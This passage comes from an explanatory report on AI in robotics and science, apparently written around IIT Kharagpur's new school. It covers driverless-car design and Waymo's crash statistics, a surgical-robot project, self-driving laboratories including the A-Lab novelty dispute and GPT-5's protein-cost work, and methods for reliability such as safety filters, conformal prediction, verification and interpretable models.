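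India already supplies some of this data. In November 2025 the Los Angeles Times described workers at Objectways, a data company in the Tamil Nadu town of Karur, who wore cameras on their heads and folded hand towels hundreds of times for customers building robots. The work brings wages to a small town, but companies elsewhere own the models and keep most of the profit. An Indian institute that collected its own recordings could keep them and choose tasks that matter locally, such as sorting produce at a wholesale market. It would probably have to specialise, since it couldn't match Figure's budget.

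### How a driverless car decides

A driverless car avoids some of these difficulties because it only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and ordinary drivers produce enormous amounts of data. But its mistakes are far more dangerous, so engineers care a lot about how its software reaches a decision.

The traditional design divides the work into modules. Perception finds the road users and their positions, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses a path. Engineers can test each module separately, but each one receives only what the previous one passes on. If perception reports a ball rolling into the road only as a small moving object, the planner can't allow for a child who may be running after it.

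In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. American investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The perception software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so the car never predicted that she would cross its path. The system's design contributed to her death, but it also allowed the investigators to work out in detail what had gone wrong.

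The alternative is a single trained network that turns camera images directly into a path, as ALVINN did on a small scale. It can use any detail in the picture, including the ball. Tesla moved its driver-assistance software towards this design in 2024. Some researchers also apply vision-language-action models to cars. NVIDIA describes a driving model built on its Alpamayo system, which learned from labels that software derived from existing vehicle data. If a car driven by a single network hits someone, investigators may have no list of detected objects to examine. Many designs now fall between the two, with separate modules that developers train together so that useful details are less likely to be lost between them.

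Tests on recorded data can easily overrate any of these designs. In 2023 Jiang-Tian Zhai and colleagues trained a small network that received the car's recent motion and a rough direction to take, but no images. On a popular test, it predicted the human driver's path about as accurately as much larger networks that used cameras. Most of the recordings showed ordinary driving, in which a car tends to keep doing what it was doing. Like the weak baselines in fluid simulation, the test made sophisticated methods look better than they were. Only actual driving, or a simulation that responds to the car's actions, can show whether a design would avoid a crash.

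### What the crash figures show

The best public evidence comes from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company and runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study of 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

The study took Waymo's crashes from the reports that the company must send to the federal regulator. It compared these with police records of human drivers' crashes on ordinary streets in the same areas, adjusted for where Waymo drives most. It also raised the human figures for minor injuries, because people often don't report these to the police. The study counted every crash involving a vehicle, whoever was at fault.

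Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 85% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%), a clear benefit of uncertain size. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common, and those that injured cyclists 82%. By June 2025, Waymo had driven 96 million miles without a driver, and it reported 91% fewer crashes with a serious injury and 80% fewer with any injury.

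Waymo has an interest in the result, but its data are public, so other researchers can repeat the comparison. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers would have had. Claims depend partly on who was responsible, so they help answer the objection that the crash counts ignore fault.

Some of the advantage may come from the conditions. Robotaxis often travel between customers with nobody inside to injure. They are also newer than the average car and drive in places that the company has mapped in detail. A car can also be dangerous without crashing. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin.

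Waymo's results also do not apply to other companies. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise in San Francisco. The robotaxi ran over her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, later closed the robotaxi business.

Deaths are much harder to assess because they are so rare. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. If driverless cars cause deaths at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 million, a company needs enough miles to make that chance less than 5% at exactly that rate:

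n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 × 100 million = 300 million miles.

A fleet driving two million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in 2025, would need almost three years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by early 2025. Other vehicles hit the Waymo cars in both crashes, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include them.

The company also changes its software all the time. If a new version drives differently, it isn't obvious how many of the miles driven on older versions are still relevant. Researchers therefore rely on injuries and crashes in which an airbag inflates, which happen often enough to measure. They assume that software that prevents these will also prevent deaths. This assumption is reasonable, but a rare kind of failure could make it false.

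### Driving in India

India needs safer driving more than the United States does, and its driving conditions are harder for the software. The road transport ministry counted about 173,000 road deaths in 2023. Riders and passengers on two-wheelers made up about 45% of them and pedestrians about 20%. In the United States, motorcyclists account for only about 15% of road deaths. A driverless car in India would therefore spend much more of its time near people who have no vehicle body to protect them.

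Software from abroad has trouble even recognising what is on an Indian road. In 2019 Girish Varma and colleagues at IIIT Hyderabad and elsewhere published the India Driving Dataset, with about 10,000 labelled images from roads in and around Hyderabad and Bengaluru. They had to add categories such as auto-rickshaws, animals and the muddy but drivable ground beside the road. Leading networks were much less accurate on these images than on a similar dataset from European cities.

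More Indian images can fix much of that, but drivers' behaviour is a harder problem. Where drivers ignore lanes and merge by edging forward, each person's movement depends on what the others do. A car that waits for a clear gap may never move, while one that pushes in has to predict correctly who will give way. Simulations can help with unusual sights. In February 2026, Waymo described a world model that could generate an encounter with an elephant. Simulating twenty motorcyclists reacting to a car and to each other is probably harder.

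Safety would also be harder to measure. The World Health Organization estimated about 217,000 Indian road deaths in 2021, roughly 40% more than the police recorded. Official statistics usually give deaths per person or per vehicle rather than per kilometre driven. To show that a driverless car was safer than Indian drivers, researchers would first have to establish how dangerous those drivers are on the same roads.

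Politics may also delay driverless cars in India. In December 2023 Nitin Gadkari, the road transport minister, said he would never allow them because millions of drivers would lose their jobs. Research has continued on private ground. IIT Hyderabad has a test track for autonomous vehicles, funded by the same national programme as Kharagpur's AI4ICPS hub, and a student group at Kharagpur has built small driverless vehicles for competitions for more than a decade. Vehicles for farms, mines and campuses are a more realistic early use of the School's research than city taxis, because these sites have less traffic and their owners can keep people out of the way.

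### Surgical robots at Kharagpur

Kharagpur's clearest existing project in intelligent robotics is MANAS (Multi-modal AI in Navigation & Automation for Surgical Robotics). Kolkata Konnect's *IIT Kharagpur inaugurates MANAS* (2025) reports that the institute launched it with the Intuitive Foundation in December 2025. The foundation is a charity funded by Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot.

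Central Chronicle's *IIT Kharagpur launches research programme with intuitive foundation to advance robotic-assisted surgery* reports that the researchers will start by working with Nil Ratan Sircar Medical College and Hospital in Kolkata to document how surgeons remove gallbladders. They want to use these records to build a digital model of the whole process, from diagnosis to recovery. Software could then warn a surgeon who departs from safe practice, or help to trace the cause of a complication.

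The second aim is to automate a few steps. The Week's *IIT-Kharagpur ties up with Intuitive Foundation to develop AI-driven models* (2025) reports that the researchers will look for repetitive tasks and key decisions, and leave the harder judgements to the surgeon. Debdoot Sheet, one of the project's leaders, says the simpler and more repeatable steps are the ones to automate.

They will test this on the da Vinci Research Kit, which consists of parts from retired surgical robots. Forty engineering groups in 11 countries use it, according to the foundation's president, Catherine Mohr. The Kharagpur project will use the robot only on artificial tissue and anatomical models.

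Researchers elsewhere are further along with the same operation. In July 2025, Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders from dead pigs without human help. The robot used the same research kit and had learned by imitation. The procedure had 17 steps, and a second model monitored the robot's progress and sent it corrections in words. A robot that had a 95% chance of succeeding at each step and couldn't recover from errors would have had less than one chance in a thousand of completing all eight procedures.

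Eight successes are still a small sample. A robot with a true success rate of 69% would complete eight operations in a row about 5% of the time. And dead tissue doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing. Kharagpur's artificial tissue is a safer place to begin, but working on it is even less like a real operation. The recordings from Kolkata may be the project's most useful product, because they can show how often real operations depart from the plan and what surgeons do then.

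## Scientific AI and experiments run by AI

Laboratory robots usually have an easier job than surgical ones. They handle standard containers in fixed places, and a ruined sample rarely hurts anyone. Deciding what to put in the containers is harder, and AI can now help with that too.

Kharagpur's statement lists scientific AI and "AI-enabled experimentation" as separate areas but defines neither. AI has advanced further in prediction, and in reasoning that a computer can check, than in choosing and running experiments.

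### Predicting and reasoning

The best-known predictions are of protein shapes. A protein is a long chain that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In July 2022 Google DeepMind released predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known at the time. Biologists now use them routinely, though a protein's shape alone does not show whether a drug will work.

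AI has reasoned best in mathematics, as in the 2026 proof about singularities in fluids, and is further behind in the natural sciences. On 30 September 2026, Sweden's Chalmers University of Technology described an updated version of Eve, a robot system that works on baker's yeast. Eve combines language models with software that draws strict logical conclusions. According to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), the system identified biological questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and used them to refine its store of knowledge.

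In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) points out that answers are harder to check in biomedicine than in mathematics. A computer can often check a candidate solution to a mathematical problem immediately and at almost no cost, so software can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the good ones. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result may settle only part of the question.

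### How a self-driving laboratory chooses

In a self-driving laboratory, software proposes an experiment, machines carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software updates its model before proposing the next experiment. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that a robot working through a fixed list of tests is only automated, not self-driving, because its results do not affect what it does next.

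Suppose the software has to choose between two recipes for a chemical. It expects recipe A to give a yield of 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and recipe B to give 55%, with a standard deviation of 15. A common method, the upper-confidence rule, scores each recipe by

expected yield + c × standard deviation,

and picks the higher score. With c = 1, the software tries B.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
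|---|---|---|
| Expected yield | 60 | 55 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 15 |
| Score | 65 | 70 |
| Chance that the yield is above 70 | 2% | 16% |

B is the better choice here because the aim is to find an excellent recipe by the end of the search, and B is about seven times as likely to be one. A would be better if this were the last experiment. The rule selects B whenever c is above 0.5, so researchers can set c lower when they have only a few tests left.

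The software can then update its estimate with the formula used to correct the tea's temperature estimate. If the measurement has a typical error of 5 points, the estimate moves 90% of the way to the measured yield. A yield of 50% would change B's estimate to 50.5 ± 4.7 and its score to about 55, so the software would try A next. A yield of 68% would raise B's score to about 71, and the software would stay with B. A real system would also revise its estimates for similar recipes, which lets it search thousands of possibilities with far fewer tests.

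The upper-confidence rule does not account for the cost of a test. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a fuller rule, which adds the expected value of the result to the information it would provide, then subtracts penalties for cost and risk. If B used up a scarce ingredient and the laboratory set the penalty at 6 points, B's score would drop to 64, below A's.

### The A-Lab dispute

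The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

The targets were crystals that calculations predicted would be stable. For each one, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it based on similar materials, and another model chose the temperature. Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and X-rayed it. If less than half of the product was the target, the software looked for another way to make it.

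The software used thermodynamics to find better reaction routes. Powders often react in stages, and a very stable intermediate compound can leave too little energy to drive the last stage. For example, one calcium iron phosphate first formed through intermediates that left only 8 units of energy for the final reaction. The software found a route that left 77, and the yield rose by about 70%.

The A-Lab's problem was identifying what it had made. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and the lab's software matched each pattern to structures that might have produced it. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) checked the results by hand in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the materials was new. They found that the automated matching was unreliable and that known compounds,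 or mixtures of them, often explained a pattern better than the target material did.

Leeman and colleagues also found a problem with the predictions, which assumed that every element in a crystal keeps to its own positions. In many real crystals, two elements share the same positions at random. They judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew. X-rays may not reveal the difference if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons.

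Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, answered an early version of the criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he offered more data and maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

A formal correction followed in January 2026, according to Helix (2026). In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they had meant new to the software that proposed the recipes, not necessarily new to science. They dropped one compound because it had been in the training data. They re-analysed the other 40 by hand, and outside reviewers checked the work. The re-analysis confirmed 36 and left four uncertain, so the count is now 36 out of 57.

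The correction does not refute the critics' point about novelty. Under the correction, a target counts as made even if its atoms are partly shuffled, so the A-Lab can count a sample as a success while Leeman and colleagues classify it as a known compound. The claim that robots can make most of the compounds on a list has held up much better than the claim to have discovered dozens of new materials, which has not survived scrutiny.

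The A-Lab's learning loop also contributed less than the headline suggested, since only six of the 36 compounds needed it. The other 30 came from the first recipes, which the software had modelled on published ones. Of the 353 recipes the A-Lab tried, 30% worked.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

A self-driving laboratory can save time because its robots run more tests or its software picks better ones. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (2026) measures the second effect with an "acceleration factor", which counts how many fewer experiments the software needs to reach the same goal. Most of the impressive recent results mix the two effects.

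The largest of these campaigns connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, to make protein more cheaply. The protein was made in a liquid extract of broken-open bacteria rather than in living cells. GPT-5 designed plates that each held four copies of 78 different recipes. Robots mixed the ingredients, left them to react for about 20 hours and measured how brightly the protein glowed.

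In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that the system tested 29,527 recipes in six rounds over six months. The best one made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published figure of $698. The $422 figure comes from tests in which Ginkgo's staff repeated the best recipes by hand in larger tubes.

GPT-5's choices account for only part of the saving. After the third round, the researchers improved the bacterial extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 web access and the paper that reported the previous record. Extract and DNA had made up more than 90% of that recipe's cost. The new protocol used less of both and fixed their amounts for every reaction, so GPT-5 did not choose those amounts. With the old amounts and the new yield, the cost would have been roughly $530 per gram.

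The $698 figure also comes from another team's paper rather than a side-by-side test. The recipes may not suit other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on twelve others, only six appeared in amounts large enough to see on a standard laboratory gel. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the result covers one protein and one production system.

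A Canadian-led search for a catalyst to turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics, using electricity relied more on its chemists. The equipment could test 30 candidates in two hours, and chemists could read and edit the model's rules. The search took five weeks, against an estimated 60 by conventional methods, according to *The convergent laboratory* (2026). The twelvefold gain is impressive, but it depends on that estimate because nobody ran the conventional search for comparison.

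Physicists at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had expected to spend years refining a technique for controlling LED light. An AI-run laboratory improved their best result fourfold in about five hours, according to Sandia's *Physicists employ AI labmates to supercharge LED light control*.

Solar cells have the advantage that accredited laboratories can certify their efficiency. *Autonomous closed-loop framework for reproducible perovskite solar cells* describes software that picked out a promising molecule for treating defects in the cells, then adjusted the manufacturing process as results came in. The best cells converted 27.22% of sunlight into electricity (27.18% certified). They were about two millimetres across, and panels some 400 times larger reached 23.49%. *Agentic Robotic Boxes for Perovskite Solar Cell Fabrication with Recipe Language Model* describes a separate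 project in which 11 robotic boxes made and tested 50,764 cells, the best of which reached 27.0% (26.5% certified). Certification confirms that the cells work, but it doesn't show that the software found them faster than chemists would have.

A much smaller study gives a cleaner measure of the software's choices. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an AI agent that looked for the best oxidant for making a dye. In a replay of stored measurements, the agent reached the best condition at about its seventh test, while a random order would take 14.5 tests on average, an acceleration factor of about two. The agent found the best condition every time it had at least eight tests. The random average implies that there were 28 conditions, so eight random tests would include the best one only 29% of the time. Chemists also confirmed that the agent had read the measurements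 correctly and marked the right experiments as failures.

Outperforming random order is a weak test, because a good chemist would do so too. A more demanding test would take place in a laboratory and compare the AI with experienced chemists given the same robots and the same number of experiments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study which found that models that answered questions well were not reliably good at designing, running and analysing experiments.

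### What limits the speed

Better ideas help less when testing them takes most of the time. If a team spends one day a week choosing experiments and four days running them, software that made every choice instantly would make the team only 25% faster. Ginkgo's robots could run thousands of reactions side by side, but each reaction still took about 20 hours, so a recipe that depended on one day's results had to wait until the next day.

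Robots save some of the remaining time. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. But a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop everything until an alert wakes a student, who logs in and fixes the problem. The laboratory is also limited by its equipment. Eleven of its 17 failures in 2023 involved slow reactions. Two more compounds formed when the researchers reground the failed samples by hand and heated them more strongly, but the software's options included neither regrinding nor longer heating.

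Measurement error is a subtler problem. In the first round at Ginkgo, results from identical copies of a recipe often differed by more than 40%, so a 10% improvement would have been undetectable. People fixed much of this by changing the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them accurately, which reduced the typical scatter to 17%.

Even with a typical error of 17%, some of the thousands of recipes tested will look better than they are by chance. Averaging four copies reduces the error to 8.5%, but if all 7,809 recipes in the last round had been equally good, the best-looking one would still have seemed about 30% better than average. That is as large as the 27% rise in yield that Smith and colleagues report. Luck probably explains little of their figure, because it comes from the repeat tests in tubes, but a laboratory that skipped the repeats could easily report an improvement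 that did not exist.

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* warns that a single bad reading can also mislead the search. If a blocked pipette made recipe B appear to yield 20%, the software would lower its estimate to 23.5% and probably never try B again. The remedy is to repeat surprising results before acting on them, which means testing fewer new recipes.

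Some errors persist when an experiment is repeated, and only a control experiment reveals them. Google has tested an AI system that designs molecules and tries them out with a liquid-handling robot. In one search, the system seemed to have found a better molecule for recognising the protein myoglobin. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026) reports that a control showed the molecule was not really recognising its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Researchers still review its designs and supervise the robot.

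Automation can make results more reproducible, since a machine repeats a movement more consistently than a person does. The production line that made the 27.22% solar cells was nearly five times as consistent as manual work, according to *Autonomous closed loop framework for reproducible perovskite solar cells*. But consistency within one laboratory does not guarantee that another will get the same result. Recipes at Ginkgo typically produced several times as much protein in tubes as in small wells, probably because more oxygen reached the liquid.

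*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a false sentence from a language model is merely undesirable, while a wrong command can damage equipment or endanger people. Ginkgo's software therefore checked each design before the robots ran it, and only two of the 480 plates had serious flaws. In one of them, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, and every well received only two kinds of sugar.

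### What Kharagpur could do with this

"AI-enabled experimentation" could mean anything from a program that suggests the next test to a building full of robots. Carnegie Mellon University in the United States has chosen the large version, with more than 80 major instruments in 60,000 square feet, according to *The convergent laboratory*. The School could start with one instrument. Aspuru-Guzik's agent worked with a machine many chemistry departments already own, which separates and weighs molecules.

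The first project would need a test that is quick, cheap and repeatable. Screening dyes or catalysts would work well, since a student could see dozens of results in a term. Many medical questions would be unsuitable because a patient's response may take months and depends on much besides the treatment. The doctors the School hopes to attract might learn more by starting with stored samples or past measurements.

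Connecting the equipment would take more work than choosing the algorithm. Bai, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Self-Building Labs* that giving a self-driving laboratory a new ability usually requires specialist engineers. Their system uses AI agents to write the controls and practise each operation in a digital twin before people approve a physical trial. It has run a 96-well experiment on quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow. If this approach spreads, a small school could automate its instruments with far fewer engineers, but it would still need someone who could tell when a robot had moved incorrectly.

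The A-Lab dispute supports Chakraborty's view that people should combine AI with knowledge of their own field. The robots and the recipe software worked fairly well, and the mistakes came from interpreting X-ray patterns without enough knowledge of chemistry. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that until software can handle shuffled atoms, a knowledgeable person has to work out what the laboratory has made. Students at the School would need to learn how their instruments can give misleading results, how to design controls and how to estimate errors. They could practise on the A-Lab's published X-ray data before the School owned any robots.

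People can also help choose the experiments. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago have proposed an "AI advisor" that lets scientists and software share control, according to UChicago PME's *"AI advisor" helps self-driving labs share control*. The School could run its own comparison by giving students, software and a random-number generator 20 tests each on the same problem, then repeating the best recipe several times.

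## Reliability, explanation and accountability

The School promises "reliable, explainable and responsible" AI for uses that demand physical accuracy, robustness and accountability, Business Standard reports. A robot that misjudges a movement beside a person, for example, may cause irreversible harm, whereas researchers could publish a correction when the A-Lab misread its X-ray patterns. The institute hasn't said how anyone would check for these qualities, and without a check almost any system could be described this way.

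### Three words that need a test

A system is reliable if it does a stated job, at a stated rate of success, under stated conditions. Testers can check a claim such as "on dry roads in daylight, below 50 km/h, the car stops for a pedestrian at least 999 times in 1,000", but not one such as "the braking software works well". To support the first claim with 95% confidence, they would need about 3,000 approaches without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for road deaths. They should spread these trials over all the promised conditions. A robust system keeps its success rate across that whole range.

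A system is explainable to a particular kind of user if that user can find out the true reason it gave an output. An engineer and a nurse may need quite different explanations. If a car's software reports that it braked for a cyclist, engineers can erase the cyclist from the recorded images and see whether the software still brakes. They can also ask users to predict what the system will do in new cases. If users who have seen the explanations predict no better than users who haven't, the explanations are not much use.

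"Responsible" describes the people around a system more than the software. Before a robot starts work in a hospital, it should be clear who may switch it off, which organisation keeps records for an investigator, and who pays if it hurts a patient. Companies often include fairness in responsibility too, for example whether a car detects children as well as it detects adults.

A system can have one of these qualities without the others. The formula for the steel beam is completely explainable but badly wrong for a very heavy weight. A lift that fails once in ten million trips is reliable, but if its maker, its owner and the maintenance firm have all disclaimed liability, it may be hard to hold anyone accountable for that failure.

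In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model, made of readable rules, had learned from the same records that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using that pattern to send them home could have killed them. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see. Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, described the case with several colleagues in 2015.

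### A filter that overrides the model

Engineers can make a robot safer, even if they don't understand its model, by placing a small program between the model and the motors. This program, called a safety filter, passes on acceptable commands and changes the others.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.2 m from a wall. If it is d metres away, its remaining margin is d − 0.2. The filter limits its approach speed to

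v ≤ α(d − 0.2),

where α is the fraction of the margin that it may use up per second. With α = 1, the robot may move at 0.8 m/s from 1 m away, but at only 0.1 m/s from 0.3 m. If the model asks for 0.5 m/s at 0.3 m, the filter sends 0.1 m/s to the motors. If the model asks for 0.05 m/s, the filter leaves the command alone.

A robot that always moves at the limit loses its margin the way the cup of tea lost its extra heat, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Starting 1 m from the wall, it is 49 cm away after one second and 24 cm away after three, and it never reaches 20 cm.

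Engineers call the margin a control barrier function. Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada showed in 2014 how to use one as a filter, with a car's cruise control as their example. For a robot with many joints, the filter searches for the command u that is closest to the model's command u₀:

minimise |u − u₀|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where h is the margin and dh/dt is how fast it changes. An ordinary computer can usually solve this many times a second. The calculation takes no account of how the model reached its command, so it works equally well for a model with two parameters or five billion.

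The filter's reliability depends on the robot and its sensors. From 5 m away, the simple rule allows 4.8 m/s, but a robot that can brake at only 2 m/s² would need 5.8 m to stop and would hit the wall. Lowering α to 0.64 reduces the top speed to 3.1 m/s and keeps the required braking just within the robot's ability. A faulty sensor is more dangerous because the filter cannot detect the fault. If every reading is 10 cm too long, the robot will creep to within 10 cm of the wall while the filter still shows a margin.

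People make the calculation harder because they move. If someone 1 m away walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.2 m/s to satisfy the rule, and faster as the person gets closer. If there is a wall behind it, the robot may have no acceptable command left. A filter also covers only the hazards that engineers have written into it, so a robot that keeps its distance from every wall and person can still leave a pan of oil on a lit stove.

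### Error bounds from past mistakes

Engineers can allow for sensor errors by adding a buffer to the 0.2 m. They can calculate how large the buffer should be from the system's past errors using conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s.

Suppose a model estimates distances from camera images. Engineers test it on 99 scenes it did not train on, measure the true distances with a tape, and rank the errors from smallest to largest. The 90th error is 4 cm. If they attach "±4 cm" to every new estimate, the true distance will fall within that range at least 90% of the time.

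The reason is simple. If the new scene comes from the same conditions as the 99 test scenes, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of taking one of the first 90. In general, for a coverage of c with n test scenes, engineers use the error at position

c × (n + 1), rounded up.

A 99.9% bound needs at least 999 tests. The method needs no knowledge of the model's inner workings, and the errors don't have to follow a bell curve.

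Robots can use the same idea to decide when to ask for help. In 2023 Allen Ren and colleagues described a robot that was told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one were on the counter. The software used its past errors to determine which actions it could rule out. If more than one remained, the robot asked the person which bowl to use.

The 90% is an average, which can hide a dangerous minority of cases. If a fifth of the scenes are rainy, the bound could hold in 97% of dry scenes and only 62% of rainy ones, and still hold 90% of the time overall. Rare errors also become regular when the bound is checked often. If a filter checks a 99.9% bound ten times a second, an error will fall outside the bound about once every 100 seconds.

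The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. If winter fog in Delhi doubled every error, the ±4 cm range would contain the true distance only about 59% of the time, assuming bell-shaped errors, and the software would still report 90%. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adjusting the range as results come in. In a simple version, the software widens the range by 9 mm after each miss and narrows it by 1 mm after each success, which balances out when one estimate in ten misses. But the software needs the true distance soon after each estimate, and it widens the range only after a miss. These limitations are tolerable when forecasting electricity demand, but much less so for a robot next to a patient.

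### Proofs about software

Tests sample the situations that a system might meet. Formal verification proves a property for all of them, within stated limits. Take a tiny network that sets the robot's approach speed:

v = 0.9 × max(0, d − 0.3).

The term max(0, …), a standard building block of neural networks, outputs zero until its input becomes positive. An engineer wants to prove that this network never exceeds the filter's limit of d − 0.2 at any distance from 0.2 m upwards. There are infinitely many such distances, but two checks cover them all. Up to 0.3 m, the network outputs zero, and the limit is never below zero. Beyond 0.3 m, the speed is 0.9d − 0.27, which is lower than the limit by 0.1d + 0.07.

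Every extra block can double the number of cases. With 300 blocks there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, found a way to avoid examining most of the cases. They applied it to networks of this size from a prototype system that warns drones about approaching aircraft. They proved several safety properties and also found an input for which one network gave advice it should not have given.

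Later tools can handle larger networks, but none close to the size of a model like π0.7, which has 5 billion parameters. Proving that a car always stops for a child would also require a mathematical definition of which images contain a child, and nobody has one.

Verifying the monitor around a large model makes more sense than verifying the model itself. Lui Sha described this design in 2001: a complicated controller does the work, while a simple monitor watches it and switches to a simple backup when the machine gets close to danger. An engineer could leave a robot's model unverified and prove that the monitor never passes on a speed above the limit. The proof would cover only a small part of the robot, and it would still assume that the distance reading is accurate, the brakes work and the code on the chip matches the code the engineer verified.

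### Readable models and their critics

Chakraborty's wish to move beyond black boxes has a well-known academic defence. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand instead of trying to explain black boxes.

Explanations often come from a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin pointed out that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

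Heat maps have a different weakness. They highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer, but they don't show how the network used those parts. Rudin printed two heat maps for one photograph of a husky, one to explain the label "husky" and the other to explain the label "flute", and they looked much the same. Julius Adebayo and colleagues had found in 2018 that some kinds of heat map hardly changed after the researchers replaced the numbers a network had learned in training with random ones.

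Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate. Her main example came from criminal justice. Some American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS, whose questionnaire has more than 130 items, to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A short list of rules predicted new arrests about as well in data from Florida. It predicts an arrest if the person

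- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- has more than three earlier offences at any age.

Anyone can apply these rules by hand and object to them.

Unlike age or past offences, a single pixel from a robot's camera means nothing by itself. Rudin's group has still built readable networks for images, including one that identifies a bird by highlighting parts of it that resemble parts of birds in the training pictures. But Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that the parts such a network treats as similar can look different to a person, and that compressing an image slightly could change the matches.

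The philosopher Alex John London made a more basic objection in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered how it works, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it worked. On this view, patients should care much more about whether someone has properly tested a medical AI system than about whether anyone can explain it.

Readable models do not always help their users. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked about 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its answers. But they were no better at judging when to follow it, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them.

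London's standard works well when a trial can measure the harm that matters. It is harder to apply to rare accidents, or to a model like the one for pneumonia, which was accurate on the hospital's records but would have been dangerous in use. Rudin's approach fits decisions that depend on a few measured quantities, such as closing a bridge when the river passes a certain height. Black boxes are much better than readable models at recognising a child in a camera image. A robot could sensibly combine the two, using a black box to identify what is around it and a readable rule to limit its speed.

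### Does building in physics make AI safer?

The School's plan also suggests making AI more reliable by building scientific principles into it. The argument is that a model bound by the laws of physics cannot make certain absurd mistakes, so people can trust it more in situations its data did not cover.

A model that has to conserve mass cannot predict that a sealed tank will fill itself. The same law can expose faults without past examples to learn from. If 10 litres a minute flow into a tank and 6 flow out, the tank should gain 4 litres a minute. If the level sensor shows the water falling, either the tank is leaking or at least one of the instruments is wrong.

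Building in physics also makes it easier to prove how a system will behave. In 2019 Guanya Shi and colleagues combined standard equations of flight with a small neural network in a drone controller. The network predicted only the extra forces from air pushed against the ground, which are hard to write down. Because they limited how sharply the network's output could change, they could prove that the drone would stay close to its intended path. It landed more accurately than with the equations alone. This comparison shows that the network helped, but it is little evidence of how much physics would improve a controller that relied only on learning.

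How engineers add the physics affects whether a model can produce physically impossible output. A physics-informed network can still violate its equations after training, as the 27% error on Burgers' equation showed. Only designs that enforce the equations exactly rule this out, for example by calculating the last flow in a pipe network from the others so that the total always balances.

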